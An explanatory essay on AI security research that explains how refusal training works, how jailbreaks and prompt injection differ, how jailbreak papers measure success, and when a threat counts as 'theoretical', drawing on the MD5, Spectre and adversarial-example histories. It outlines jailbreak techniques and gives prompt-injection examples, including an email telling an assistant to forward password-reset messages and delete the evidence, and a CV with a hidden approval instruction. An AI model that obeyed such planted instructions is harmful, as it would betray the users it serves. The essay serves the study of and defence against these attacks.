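# Theoretical and real threats in AI security research, and the judging of jailbreak papers

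## Language-model attacks and the terms used to judge them

A jailbreak is an input that gets a language model to give a user help that its safeguards are meant to block. The model may be a commercial chat assistant such as ChatGPT or one that anybody can download and run. The help may be a recipe for a nerve agent, working malicious code, or only an insult. Researchers have published jailbreaks in large and growing numbers since 2023, and they disagree about how many put anybody in danger. They disagree partly about facts and partly about terms, because security engineers distinguish between "vulnerability", "exploit", "threat" and "risk", while people use them interchangeably in ordinary speech.

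### How a chat model comes to refuse

A language model is first trained to predict text. Given a passage, it computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word), picks one, adds it to the passage and repeats the process. Because it is trained on a very large amount of text, it also learns much of what that text contains, including dangerous instructions. At this stage it has no particular tendency to refuse requests.

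Developers add refusal by further training. In the simplest version, supervised fine-tuning, the developer assembles ordinary requests with good answers, adds harmful requests that each come with a polite refusal, and adjusts the model until it imitates both. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), a paper about models that refuse too readily, gives the quantity that this training minimises:

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{M}\sum_{(x,y)\,\in\, G \cup S}\;\sum_{k=1}^{|y|}\log p_\theta(y_k \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{k-1})$$

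Here $x$ is a request, $y$ is the answer that the developer wants, $|y|$ tokens long, and $p_\theta$ is the probability that a model with parameters $\theta$ gives to each token in turn. $G$ holds the ordinary pairs, $S$ holds the harmful requests with their refusals, and $M$ is the total number of pairs in both. Training makes a refusal more probable after a harmful request in the same way that it makes any other answer more probable after an ordinary one. Bianchi and colleagues reported in 2023 that refusals amounting to about 5% of the training pairs were often enough to get safe answers to about 95% of toxic prompts.

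Commercial developers added other methods to such demonstrations. *RISA* (2026) recounts that OpenAI trained InstructGPT with both demonstrations and reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rank the model's answers, a second model learns to predict the rankings, and the first model is then trained to produce answers that the second scores highly. In another method, the model criticises and rewrites its own answers and is then trained on the rewritten ones.

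Safety training makes a model likely to refuse requests that resemble the harmful ones in its training, but it does not give the model explicit rules for deciding doubtful cases. Developers cannot simply strengthen this tendency, because too much safety training makes a model refuse harmless requests as well. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) compared three ways of training refusal on three open models of eight or nine billion parameters. The goal was refusal that did not depend on a few fragile components, did not reduce general ability, and could be corrected with small edits. No method achieved all three. Because the models are small, the result is better evidence about the training methods than about any large commercial product.

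Refusal training is only one safeguard, a term for any measure meant to stop harmful use. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a review for policymakers chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes how developers combine safeguards in training, at deployment and in monitoring afterwards, so that one failure does less damage. Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI* lists some of the layers: a model that refuses, filters on inputs and outputs, and tracking after release. A company can also check who its customers are and close their accounts.

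### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

The essay *Do not write that jailbreak paper* suggests thinking of refusal as a security feature and of a jailbreak as a way round it. The term comes from unlocking an iPhone's operating system to reach features that Apple had closed off. The forbidden knowledge is still in the model, because refusal training teaches it when to withhold an answer but does not reliably erase the answer. A jailbreak changes the input until refusal is no longer the likely continuation. Early on, an instruction never to refuse could be enough. Later attacks wrapped the request in fiction or computer code, spread it over a long conversation, or added a string of characters found by an optimisation program.

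Mia, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge", a type of survey in the security field), observe that current models often resist plain harmful requests better than the models on which researchers developed many of the known attacks. Carefully built prompts still get through. How often they do seems to depend a good deal on who developed the model. FAR.AI's *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports tests of widely accessible jailbreaks against the safeguards of leading systems in two areas, offensive hacking and weapons of mass destruction. Some systems resisted the families of jailbreak tested, while others had numerous vulnerabilities.

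People often confuse prompt injection with jailbreaking, but it is a different attack. Simon Willison, a programmer who named prompt injection in September 2022, complains of this confusion. Willison (2025), in *My Lethal Trifecta talk at the Bay Area AI Security Meetup*, imagines an assistant that reads and answers a user's email. A stranger emails the user with instructions for the assistant to find any emails about password resets, forward them to the stranger and delete the evidence. If the assistant obeys, the user loses the accounts. The user asked for nothing forbidden, and forwarding email is part of the assistant's job.

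In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and gets the model to break the developer's policy; any victim is a third person outside the conversation. In a prompt injection, the user is the victim, and the attacker does not need to use the system directly. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C (2025) gives the example of a job applicant who hides an instruction in a CV so that the recruiter's software will approve it for interview. He traces the weakness to the design of language models, which receive the recruiter's instructions and the applicant's CV as one stretch of text and predict what comes next. Language models lack the boundary between instructions and data that older kinds of software can enforce, and he thinks the problem may never go away completely.

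Jailbreaks and injections can overlap, for example when a poisoned web page makes an agent (a model that can use tools and carry out tasks) do something its developer forbade. Mia and colleagues count an injection as a jailbreak only when, as here, it gets past an explicit safety policy.

### Vulnerability, exploit, threat and risk

Suppose a company sells a chat assistant that refuses to write letters impersonating a bank, but will write one if the request is framed as a scene in a novel. That weakness is a *vulnerability*, a property of the system that exists whether or not anyone uses it. A particular text that takes advantage of the weakness is an *exploit*. One vulnerability can have many exploits, so a developer who blocks a single wording may not have removed the underlying weakness.

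A *threat* is a person or event that could do harm by way of the vulnerability. Here it is a fraudster who steals from pensioners and has an account with the company. He was a threat before the exploit existed and remains one after the company fixes the vulnerability. *Risk* combines how likely the harm is with how bad it would be, and in the simplest calculation it is the product of the two. Estimating it requires information from outside the model, such as whether the fraudster already has letters that work, whether the bank would stop the transfer, and whether the company would notice him and close the account.

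David C's advice on prompt injection relies on these distinctions. He calls it a class of vulnerability, doubts that anyone can remove it, and therefore tells system designers to reduce its likelihood or its impact. He warns that letting the model call tools exposes the system's owner to the worst an attacker could do with direct access to those tools. If the bank-letter assistant were connected to a payment system, the risk would be far greater even though the vulnerability would be the same.

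A jailbreak paper nearly always describes a vulnerability and an exploit. Whether it is also useful for assessing threat and risk depends on the assumed attacker.

### Two attackers

A threat model describes who the attacker is, what they want, what they can see and change, and what resources they have. The table gives one for the fraudster and one for a researcher who has a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model, which some developers publish).

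| | Researcher with the weights | Fraudster with a paid chat account |
|---|---|---|
| Who | A doctoral student, or a company's own testers | One person or a small gang with ordinary computer skills |
| Wants | To find out how refusal fails, and to publish | Letters that bring in money |
| Can see | Every parameter, the model's internal states, the probability of each token | The text of the replies |
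| Can change | The input, the internal states, even the weights | His own messages and the files he uploads |
| Can spend | Weeks of computing time and as many attempts as it buys | A monthly fee, some evenings, and the account itself if the company notices |

Researchers call the first attacker white-box and the second black-box. In Mia and colleagues' version, a black-box attacker controls the messages and outside content that reach the model but cannot alter the developer's instructions, the parameters or the infrastructure.

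GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient, 2023), one of the best-known white-box methods, uses a model's internals to search for a string of characters that, placed after a forbidden request, gets the model to answer it. The paper that introduced GCG found that strings built on one model often worked on others. A fraudster could in principle copy such a string without understanding the mathematics. Even so, it matters which attacker a paper assumes, and academics may be inclined to choose a strong one. A 2024 survey of industrial practitioners by Grosse and colleagues found that research often assumed more access than attackers on real systems would have.

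### The parts of a jailbreak paper

Most jailbreak papers use the same procedure. Researchers take a list of forbidden requests, choose one or more target models, and apply their method to each request. A judge then decides whether each answer counts as harmful, and the researchers report the share that do. *Jailbreak Foundry* (Fang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reran 30 published attacks in this way on ten models, the newest of which was GPT-5.1, and its set-up serves as an example here.

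Fang and colleagues took their requests from AdvBench, a 2023 list of 520 entries; JailbreakBench, another common choice, has 100. The attack methods differ in how they search for a prompt and how they disguise the request. Some generate a single prompt, some generate many and keep the best, and some revise the prompt based on the target's replies. The disguise may be a paraphrase, a story, a piece of code or a puzzle that the model has to reassemble. Fang and colleagues used GPT-4o with a fixed set of criteria as the judge; they report that it was also the most common automated judge in the 2025 papers they reproduced.

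The result is the attack success rate, or ASR. With $N$ requests, and a judge $J$ that gives 1 if the answer $y_i$ to request $x_i$ counts as a success and 0 if it does not,

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} J(x_i, y_i).$$

An attack that the judge counts as successful on 416 of AdvBench's 520 requests has an attack success rate (ASR) of 80%. The figure is easy to compare, but it can easily be misread because it depends on the judge, the list of requests and the number of attempts. It also doesn't measure what happens when the attacker uses the output, such as whether a pensioner pays the fraudster.

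### How many papers, and who reviews them

Nobody has a full count of the papers. The best recent half-yearly counts come from *Talk is (Not) Cheap* by Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues (2026), who work at the security company Palo Alto Networks and used a public database of research on attacks. Among papers that describe attacks on models in use, they found 3 from the first half of 2023, 42 from the second half, and 74, 120, 183 and 182 from the next four half-years. The first half of 2026 already had 259 when they consulted the database on 10 April.

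The database's 932 papers are a sample, and probably a rather thin one. To check its coverage, Iyer and colleagues identified 26 attack papers in an independent survey's reference list that belonged in the database, and found that it contained 8 of them. If the database misses papers at that rate everywhere, its 932 papers would represent about 3,000. Twenty-six papers are far too few for that estimate to be reliable. The jump in 2026 may also partly reflect how the database gathers recent work, but the direction of the trend is not in much doubt.

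Jailbreaks dominate the sample, with 712 papers discussing them, compared with 192 for prompt injection and 49 for attacks that slow a service down or run up its bills. (One paper can fall under several headings.) Iyer and colleagues warn against treating research attention as a measure of how much a threat matters. Distinct attacks are harder to count than papers because one attack can have many names. GCG, for example, appears in 376 papers under 29 names. After merging variant names, Iyer and colleagues still counted 1,350 distinct jailbreaks in the 712 papers. Mia and colleagues, who searched up to August 2026 and screened the results by hand, found only 116 distinct jailbreak attacks from 271 candidate studies.

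Many of these papers go to conferences, which review and publish much of the computer science research that would go to journals in other fields. At large machine-learning conferences such as NeurIPS and ICLR, several reviewers read an anonymous manuscript and score it on criteria like soundness, originality and significance. The authors reply, and a senior reviewer recommends a decision. At security conferences such as the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a programme committee can ask for revisions before it accepts a paper, and reviewers expect an explicit threat model.

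The IEEE symposium publishes a short statement of its reasons with accepted papers. It classed *SoK: Robustness in Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) as a "valuable step forward in an established field" and praised its classification of attacks and defences, its evaluation framework and its thorough testing. The statement does not mention danger to anyone, which is reasonable for a survey. Reviewers at either kind of conference mostly judge what is written in the paper. Fang and colleagues, citing work on AI research in general, consider ordinary review too slow and too coarse to catch results that others cannot reproduce.

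A paper can therefore pass review with a new method and a high success rate without establishing who would use the attack or what they would gain. *Do not write that jailbreak paper* criticizes the field for becoming a contest for slightly higher scores, but defends the work's original purpose, which it describes as testing whether developers can make a model behave as they intend. Such a test can be informative even if no criminal uses the jailbreak. This leaves open when a jailbreak paper describes a danger to somebody, and whether it needs to.

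## What it means to call a threat theoretical

People who doubt that a jailbreak endangers anybody often call it theoretical. Software companies used the word this way long before chat models existed. In the 1990s L0pht, a Boston hacker group, quoted Microsoft on its web page: "That vulnerability is completely theoretical." Under the quote it put its own motto, "Making the theoretical practical since 1992." Jericho (2017) collected the members' recollections in *That Vulnerability is "Theoretical"!*. Weld Pond remembered that a Microsoft spokesperson made the remark about a flaw and that the group wrote a working exploit in reply. Nobody has confirmed which flaw it was. Mudge linked the motto to an article in which Microsoft called the group's password-cracking program a theoretical risk and not an actual one.

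A working exploit shows that an attack is possible, which people once commonly doubted. The cryptographer Bruce Schneier, in *Debating Full Disclosure*, recalls that when researchers announced a flaw without giving details, companies would call it theoretical and deny that it existed. Jailbreak papers seldom leave room for that doubt, because they report prompts that worked on named models. A critic who calls such an attack theoretical usually accepts that it works under the paper's conditions but doubts that it matters anywhere else. The critic may have any of five reasons, and each calls for different evidence.

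### Five claims

| What "theoretical" can mean | What would settle it |
|---|---|
| The attack needs access or money that real attackers lack | A demonstration, with its costs, that uses only what such attackers have |
| The target is not a system that anyone uses | A test on products in use, and a count of how many people use them |
| Success gives the attacker nothing useful | A trial in which people try to do something with the result |
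| An easier route leads to the same harm | A comparison of people who have the attack with people who have only the usual tools |
| There is no known case of anyone doing it | One documented case refutes it; supporting it takes a search by somebody who would have noticed |

Each of the five descriptions can be true when the other four are false. People probably treat them as one because a laboratory attack on an obsolete model may fit all five. Suppose a fraudster wants letters that appear to come from a bank, the jailbreak that produces them requires a view of the model's internal states, and a dishonest employee of the developer has already used it to rob pensioners whom no other letter would have fooled. The model is in use, the letters bring in money, there is no easier way, and there are known victims. The attack is still theoretical for a fraudster with an ordinary chat account, because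 he can't see the internal states.

Now suppose that anybody could use the jailbreak and that fraudsters did, until the company withdrew the model last year. The only remaining objection is that nobody uses the target. Or suppose that the model is still available and the fraud still pays, but equally good letters are free on the web. Blocking the jailbreak would then cost the fraudster a few minutes. (Critics had raised this objection earlier about adversarial examples, inputs altered so that a classifier mislabels them.)

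An attack can succeed and still be useless. Suppose a popular assistant gives a recipe for a poison to anyone who asks in the right way, and several people have tried it, but the recipe omits a step and produces nothing. If no other source has a working recipe either, there is no easier way to get one. Finally, suppose a researcher has just discovered that an email can make a widely used assistant pay a stranger's bills. The attack is cheap and profitable, but there is no known case of anyone using it.

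The claims partly depend on each other. A documented case shows that at least one attacker had the necessary access and that the target was in use at the time. It doesn't show that the attacker gained much or lacked an easier method. Whether an attack is too expensive depends on the attacker, since a sum that would stop a fraudster may be trivial for an intelligence agency.

Academics may assume too strong an attacker, as Grosse and colleagues found, but government and law enforcement officials who visited L0pht had reportedly assumed too weak a one. In *'Microsoft Was Freaking Out'* (Fisher, 2018), an oral history of the group, the security specialist Katie Moussouris recalls hearing that the officials had expected cost to keep most attackers from finding security holes. They revised their threat model after seeing what people at L0pht could do with equipment salvaged from rubbish.

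### MD5, 2004 to 2012

For years, people could reasonably have called the attacks on MD5 theoretical, though for different reasons at different times. MD5, announced in 1991, is a hash function that turns a file of any length into a 128-bit digest. Software that signs a file actually signs its digest, so if two different files have the same digest, called a collision, a signature on one is also valid for the other. Finding a collision in a perfect hash function with $L$-bit digests takes about $2^{L/2}$ attempts, or $2^{64}$ for digests as long as MD5's.

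In 2004 Xiaoyun Wang and colleagues presented an MD5 collision that they had found with far less work. By the next year another researcher could produce one in eight hours on an ordinary computer, so cost was no longer much of an objection. The difficulty was in finding a use for a collision. An obvious target was the certificate, a signed file that links a website's name to its encryption key. Browsers trust a certificate if a recognised company, called a certificate authority, has signed it. Wang's method could produce two colliding blocks of data, $C$ and $C'$, only if everything before them was identical:

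$$\mathrm{MD5}(P \,\|\, C \,\|\, S) = \mathrm{MD5}(P \,\|\, C' \,\|\, S)$$

Here $P$ is the beginning of the file, $S$ is the end, and $\|$ joins the pieces in order. Researchers could make two certificates with different keys and the same signature, but both named the same owner because the owner's name is in $P$. Hoffman and Schneier (2005), in *Attacks on Cryptographic Hashes in Internet Protocols*, thought this would probably not help an attacker in any real case, and they seem to have been right about that particular attack.

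Marc Stevens removed the restriction in 2007 with a method that accepted two different beginnings:

$$\mathrm{MD5}(P \,\|\, C \,\|\, S) = \mathrm{MD5}(P' \,\|\, C' \,\|\, S)$$

The two certificates could now name different owners, so a successful attack would be useful to an attacker. But the attacker still had to know in advance which serial number and dates the authority would put in the certificate. *MD5 considered harmful today* (Sotirov, Stevens and colleagues, 2008) reports that people believed this required considerable control over the authority's operations. They still considered the attack "theoretical", but now because they thought real attackers lacked that access.

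Sotirov and colleagues tested that belief. They collected more than 100,000 certificates from the web, about 30,000 of which came from authorities that the Firefox browser trusted. Of those 30,000, about 9,000 used MD5, and six authorities had issued such certificates during 2008, four years after the first collision. RapidSSL, one of the six, had issued 97% of the 9,000. It numbered its certificates in sequence and issued each one exactly six seconds after the buyer's last click, so an outsider could predict a certificate's number and dates.

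The search for a collision took a little over $2^{51}$ steps, several thousand times fewer than $2^{64}$. The researchers ran most of it on 200 PlayStation 3 consoles in about 18 hours. They spent $657 on certificates, failed on three weekends because of timing, and succeeded on the fourth. Their certificate made them a certificate authority that every common browser trusted, so they could have impersonated any secure website. To prevent abuse, they had dated it to August 2004 so that browsers would reject it as expired. They first announced their talk as "Making the theoretical possible", which is also how the motto reads on L0pht's present web page.

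The remaining objection was that nobody had used the attack to do harm. Sotirov and colleagues had no indication that anyone had, but they noted that the attack had been possible in principle since May 2007 and that people relying on a certificate had no proper way to check whether it was forged. The lack of reports is therefore rather weak evidence. Microsoft (2008) published an advisory on the day of the talk. It advised certificate authorities to stop signing with MD5 but judged that the risk to customers had not increased significantly, because the researchers had withheld their method. Microsoft knew of no active attacks and planned no security update. Microsoft's *Information regarding MD5 collisions problem* (2008) added that the company had already banned MD5 from its new code.

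One of Microsoft's own older services, which issued licensing certificates to business customers, was still signing with MD5. In May 2012 security researchers announced the discovery of Flame, a spying program that disguised itself as a Windows update. Its makers had forged a Microsoft certificate with an MD5 collision. CWI (2012), the Dutch research institute where Stevens worked, dates the forgery to about February 2010, about fourteen months after the advisory and more than two years before anyone announced it. Stevens analysed the certificate and found that the attackers had used a variant no one had seen before, not his published method. He thought they might have been developing it before he released his own program in June 2009.

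Flame also shows that a difficult attack can become necessary when an easier one stops working. Microsoft's *Flame malware collision attack explained* (2012) says that on versions of Windows older than Vista, the attackers could have signed their program without a collision. Vista and later versions rejected the ordinary licensing certificate because it contained a field marked as essential that they did not recognise. The attackers needed the collision to remove that field.

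### Flaws that few people exploit

MD5 is a famous case because it went badly, so it is a poor guide to what usually happens. Spectre, a family of processor flaws that researchers disclosed in January 2018, has gone differently so far. A modern processor saves time by guessing which instructions come next and starting them early. It throws away the results of a wrong guess, but the discarded work affects how quickly the processor can fetch some data afterwards. A hostile program can measure those times to work out data it has no permission to read, such as a password.

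Nearly everybody used a processor affected by Spectre, and stolen passwords are plainly useful. Makers of processors, operating systems and browsers produced fixes over several years, some of which slowed computers down. Yet there is very little public evidence of criminals or spies using Spectre. Most criminals have an easier option, because tricking somebody into typing a password takes much less skill. In a data centre, though, a customer who rents part of a machine may have no simpler way to read another customer's data. It is hard to tell whether the fixes were worth the effort and the slowdown, because the public record would look much the same whether they prevented attacks or few attackers were ever interested.

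Spectre seems closer to the normal case than MD5, because attackers have been seen exploiting only a small share of the published software flaws in CVE, the public catalogue. The US standards agency NIST, in *Likely Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2025), cites a study that puts the share at 5%. Mertens (2026), in *Handling the CVE Flood With EPSS*, gives about 5–7%. Empirical Security (2026), announcing a new version of EPSS, a system for predicting exploitation, gives about 2.5%.

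*State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026), by the security company VulnCheck, reports a still lower rate for recent flaws. Of 1,061 flaws found with the help of AI, 14 (1.3%) had confirmed exploitation, roughly the same rate as for all flaws in the first half of the year. Recent flaws have had less time to attract attackers, which probably explains part of the lower rate. All these figures are minimums, because they leave out attacks that nobody detected. The list kept by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, is also a minimum, because it includes only flaws with evidence of exploitation.

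So a person who predicts that nobody will exploit a randomly chosen flaw will be right at least nine times in ten, as far as anyone can observe. When attackers do exploit a flaw, they often do so with little warning. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 2026* (2026) counted 884 flaws for which evidence of exploitation first appeared in 2025. Attackers had exploited 29% of them on or before the day the flaw's catalogue entry came out. Cyentia's *A Visual Exploration of Exploitation in the Wild* found that for half of the flaws that attackers exploit, the first attack comes within 139 days of publication. But it also found that 38% of current attempts are against flaws more than ten years old, so a flaw that goes unexploited for its first year is not necessarily safe.

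Defenders can predict which flaws will be exploited better than by guessing. Empirical Security reports that, by its own measurement, the new version of EPSS scores 0.633 on a scale where random guessing scores about 0.025 and perfect prediction scores 1. None of these rates transfers directly to jailbreaks, because a catalogue entry is a flaw in a particular product, while jailbreak counts are of papers or techniques, many of them variants of one another.

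### "It is theoretical, so it can wait"

People usually state this argument in one sentence, but it needs several premises:

1. The attack is theoretical in at least one of the five ways.
2. As long as that is so, the attack does no serious harm.
3. If the situation changes, defenders will find out before serious harm occurs.
4. They will then be able to change their systems in time.
5. Until then, the money and effort would do more good elsewhere.

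The last premise is often reasonable, given how few flaws attackers exploit and how much the Spectre fixes slowed computers. The argument depends mostly on the premises about warning and speed, which people seldom defend. If "theoretical" means only that no case is known, even the claim about present harm is doubtful, since the Flame malware operated for a long time before anybody knew of it.

Paul Hoffman and Bruce Schneier disagreed about whether to replace hash functions before anyone had a practical attack, and their 2005 document on the subject printed both opinions. Hoffman preferred to wait, arguing that no one had shown that the collisions had any discernible real-world effect and that it wasn't clear which replacement would be best. He also argued that changing would confuse users and stop some systems from working together. He said that a practical attack would change his mind.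 Schneier quoted a saying from the US National Security Agency, "Attacks always get better; they never get worse," and wanted everyone to start moving at once, before there was a panic.

Hoffman and Schneier agreed that every protocol should be able to switch to a different hash function. This was a sensible precaution whichever of them was right, since it would make a late change faster, but it wasn't enough. In a 2012 draft revision of their document, Hoffman and Schneier (2012) wrote that many certificate authorities had kept using MD5 after the early warnings, and that some didn't stop even after the forged authority of 2008. Microsoft (2013) released a Windows update that restricted MD5 certificates in August 2013, nine years after the first collision.

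Hoffman's side also has some support on the speed of attackers. The Microsoft blog post *Attackers vuln finders and exploits it just aint fair* (2007) dismissed as "hogwash" the idea that once one person has found a flaw, everyone else soon will. It conceded that people sometimes make the same discovery at the same time, but said that more often they don't. The low exploitation rates are at least consistent with this. The makers of Flame are a counterexample because they developed their own variant of Stevens's attack, though a single case can't show how common such parallel work is.

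Schneier's reply, that attacks improve while systems are slow to change, is strongest against the objection that attackers lack the means. Computing gets cheaper, mathematicians find shortcuts, and somebody eventually turns a difficult method into a program that others can run. People thought the RapidSSL attack would require inside access, for example, until somebody looked closely at how the company numbered its certificates.

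When a threat is called theoretical because a successful attack would be useless, the strength of the objection depends on why. Stevens made MD5 collisions useful by improving the technique. A better prompt won't help a would-be poisoner whose main difficulty is laboratory work, although a more capable model might. An attack on a system nobody uses deserves attention now only if the same weakness is likely to appear in a system people will use, as happened when prompt injection moved from demonstrations into products.

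The reply is weakest against the objection that attackers have an easier route. A fraudster with free letter templates has no reason to want a better jailbreak, however good it gets. That could change if the easier route closes, as it did for the makers of Flame with Windows Vista. The reply also doesn't show that an attack with no known case will ever have one, since most software flaws apparently never do. It shows only that waiting for the first case is a bad plan when the repair takes years.

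Language models also differ from MD5 in a way that weakens the reply. MD5 is a fixed calculation, so an attack that worked on it in 2008 still works today. Developers replace their models every few months, so a prompt that worked in the spring may fail by the autumn. Individual jailbreaks therefore do get worse, and the NSA's saying can apply only to the methods for finding new ones. A company that runs its model on its own servers can also add a filter for all its users at once, much faster than the world got rid of MD5. Such a company can often defend a decision to let an attack wait, provided it can notice when the attack starts to matter. A developer that publishes a model's weights can't recall the copies, so any flaw it leaves for later stays in every copy that people have already downloaded.

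## The earlier dispute over attacks on image and malware classifiers

Before chatbots, the dispute over whether attacks on machine learning matter was about classifiers, programs that sort inputs into categories. A classifier might label a photograph as a cat, a file as malware, or an email as spam. Thousands of papers showed how to make classifiers give the wrong answer, but most companies that ran them did little about it. Critics of jailbreak papers now repeat many of the arguments from that time, sometimes without noticing which still apply.

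### A tiny change that flips the label

In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues took photographs that a good classifier labelled correctly and altered the pixels so slightly that people usually could not see the difference. The classifier gave the altered pictures different labels. Other researchers turned this discovery into a standard problem. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, found well over fifty papers on defences that used much the same rules. The attacker receives a picture $x$ with the true label $y$ and looks for the most damaging small change $\delta$:

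$$\delta_{\text{adv}} = \underset{\|\delta\|_p < \epsilon}{\arg\max}\; L(x+\delta,\, y)$$

Here $L$ is a number that rises as the classifier's answer gets worse, $\|\delta\|_p$ is the size of the change, and $\epsilon$ is the largest size that the rules allow. In one common version, the size is the biggest change to any single pixel. An attacker who has the model's parameters can compute the gradient, which shows for each pixel how much $L$ would rise if that pixel became slightly brighter or darker. The attacker shifts all the pixels a little in the harmful direction, computes the gradient again and repeats. The score is the share of test pictures that the classifier $f$ then gets wrong:

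$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\mathbb{1}\left(f(x+\delta_{\text{adv}}) \neq y\right)\right]$$

This score was convenient because a computer could mark thousands of attacks without anyone checking the results. A change that small can't turn a cat into a dog, so the altered picture keeps its original label. Ian Goodfellow, one of Gilmer's co-authors, had helped to propose the measure as a toy problem, hoping that a solution would carry over to harder ones. Gilmer and colleagues reported that it hadn't, because the best defences were mostly fitted to the measure itself and failed against other kinds of change.

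Defences were much harder to evaluate than attacks. One misclassified input shows that an attack works, but a researcher who finds no harmful change may have searched badly, and finding the worst one is, in general, computationally intractable. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences accepted by ICLR that year and got round seven. Several of these had only made the gradient useless for finding harmful changes, which still existed. Gilmer and colleagues counted 18 published defences that later work had shown to be weaker than claimed.

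### Attackers who can change whatever they like

Gilmer and colleagues had a more basic complaint, which was that hardly any real attacker has to keep the change small. They sorted attackers by what they may submit:

- a given input with a change that no human could detect
- a given input with any change that preserves its content
- any input that would not look suspicious
- any input that carries the required content, such as an advertisement or working malware
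- anything at all

They then looked for a real product that somebody would want to attack under each rule. Pirates who stream a boxing match need to preserve its content, but they can crop the picture or film a television screen because their viewers don't mind. Spammers write their messages from scratch. A thief with a stolen phone can hold anything in front of the camera to try to unlock it. They found a convincing case for every rule except the one closest to the standard problem, which allows only undetectable changes.

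The papers' own examples were weak. Many described a self-driving car that misreads a subtly altered stop sign. Someone trying to cause a crash can knock the sign over or put a bag on it, and the car has to cope with missing signs anyway. Malware authors can rewrite their whole program as long as it still runs, so they have no reason to make only small edits. In the terms of the previous section, Gilmer and colleagues mostly argued that attackers had easier ways to cause the same harm.

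They also tried some crude attacks themselves. The best-known defended model for reading handwritten digits had resisted every small-change attack tried under the rules it was designed for. Drawing a line across the digit at a random angle fooled it after a median of six tries, and the attacker needed no knowledge of the model. An even simpler attack is to submit ordinary pictures until the classifier gets one wrong. Many defences made this attack easier because they lowered accuracy on ordinary pictures.

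Goodfellow disagreed with his co-authors about that last point, and the paper includes his dissent. He argued that the number of errors matters less to security than whether an attacker can find them easily, repeat them and use them on other models. The gradient method reliably finds errors that random sampling would almost never hit. This is a good answer to the claim that a higher ordinary error rate makes a model less secure, but it doesn't explain why an attacker would accept the limit $\epsilon$. Two years later, *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) still found it unclear how the standard problem applied to vision models in use.

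### Three industrial cases and 88 papers

At a research seminar in July 2022, several people from industry remarked that real attackers guess. Apruzzese, Anderson and four colleagues examined this claim in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2023). The group included employees of Meta, Norton and the security company Robust Intelligence, so it could describe systems that academics seldom see.

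Apruzzese and colleagues use Facebook's spam detection to show that a classifier may bear little resemblance to the target in a typical paper. The system has four layers, each of which mixes machine learning with other techniques. The upper layers stop attacks that depend on volume, including those in which an attacker sends many variants and learns from each response. The system uses neural networks mainly in the bottom layer, which few events reach. A spammer has to get past all four layers, and the response may come late or give no hint of what caused it. Apruzzese and colleagues call such a system invisible because its users may not know that it has classified them.

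The case study behind the title is about phishing, the use of fake web pages to steal passwords. Apruzzese and colleagues first searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of failures, and found no incidents involving adversarial examples. They then obtained data from a security company whose phishing detector uses deep learning. In July 2022, the detector could not confidently classify about 9,000 pages, which the company passed to human experts. Most of these pages were unlike anything in the training data. A small sample of the rest used tricks that phishers have known for decades, and no page showed signs of gradient methods.

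This is weaker evidence than the title suggests. The 9,000 pages were the ones the detector classified with low confidence, and a really good attack would make it classify a fake page as safe with high confidence, so that page would not have been among them. Apruzzese and colleagues admit that they are trying to prove a negative. In their slides, they write "We cannot prove it (yet)" about whether real attackers compute gradients, and in their poster they call for forensic methods that could tell.

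The remaining case is a 2021 contest to get phishing pages past a detector with as few queries as possible. The winning team used 320 queries and was the last to submit, while the third-place team used 608 and was the first. Both relied on knowledge of phishing rather than special algorithms. Two teams are a small sample, but they show a problem with measuring an attacker's effort by counting queries, as most attack papers did. A team can use fewer queries by spending more time on the attack.

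Apruzzese and colleagues also went through all 1,549 papers that the four leading security conferences published from 2019 to 2021 and found 88 about attacks on machine learning or defences against them. Of these, 78 (89%) tested only neural networks, 63% dealt with images and 80% used benchmark data. Three gave a cost in money, and none counted human labour. Half released their code. Even basic terms varied in meaning, since some papers gave a "white-box" attacker the training data and others did not. Apruzzese and colleagues stress that each paper's findings may be sound and that the problem is with the field as a whole.

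They take four positions. First, threat models should describe the whole system, not only the model inside it. Second, threat models should include the costs to both sides, counting people's time. This also gives value to defences against weak attackers, who are common. Third, companies should make cooperation easier, for example by paying for reports of flaws and publishing outlines of their systems. Fourth, researchers should release their code, in a culture that treats errors as something to learn from. On costs, they quote Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, who said that computing an adversarial example costs little compared with building a tool that produces varied attacks with no obvious feature in common.

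Researchers who study network intrusion detection have repeated the central claim ever since. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) and *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) both cite it, but neither adds a new search for attackers, so they add no support for the claim. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) replies that an attacker without gradients can try random changes and keep whichever works best. Real attackers may therefore never compute a gradient and still find some of the weaknesses that gradients reveal.

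### What outsiders can reach

How many systems could an outsider attack in the ways that papers describe? Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2024), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, put this to 271 people who build or run AI systems. Between April and July 2023 they asked what a third party could see, change and submit, and compared the replies with what six well-studied attacks require. (The table splits evasion, the field's name for adversarial examples, into two.)

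| Attack | What the attacker does | What an outsider must reach | Respondents whose system allows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | Corrupts training data so that the model gets worse | Training data | 6.6% |
| Backdoor | Plants a pattern in training data that later triggers a chosen answer | Training data and inputs | 4.7% |
| Evasion, white-box | Alters an input so that the model mislabels it | Inputs and the model itself | 4.1% |
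| Evasion, black-box | The same, without seeing inside the model | Inputs | 34.6% |
| Model stealing | Copies a model by studying its answers | Inputs and outputs | 35.3% |
| Membership inference | Works out whether a record was in the training data | Inputs and outputs | 37.3% |
| Attribute inference | Works out properties of the training data | The model itself | 4.8% |

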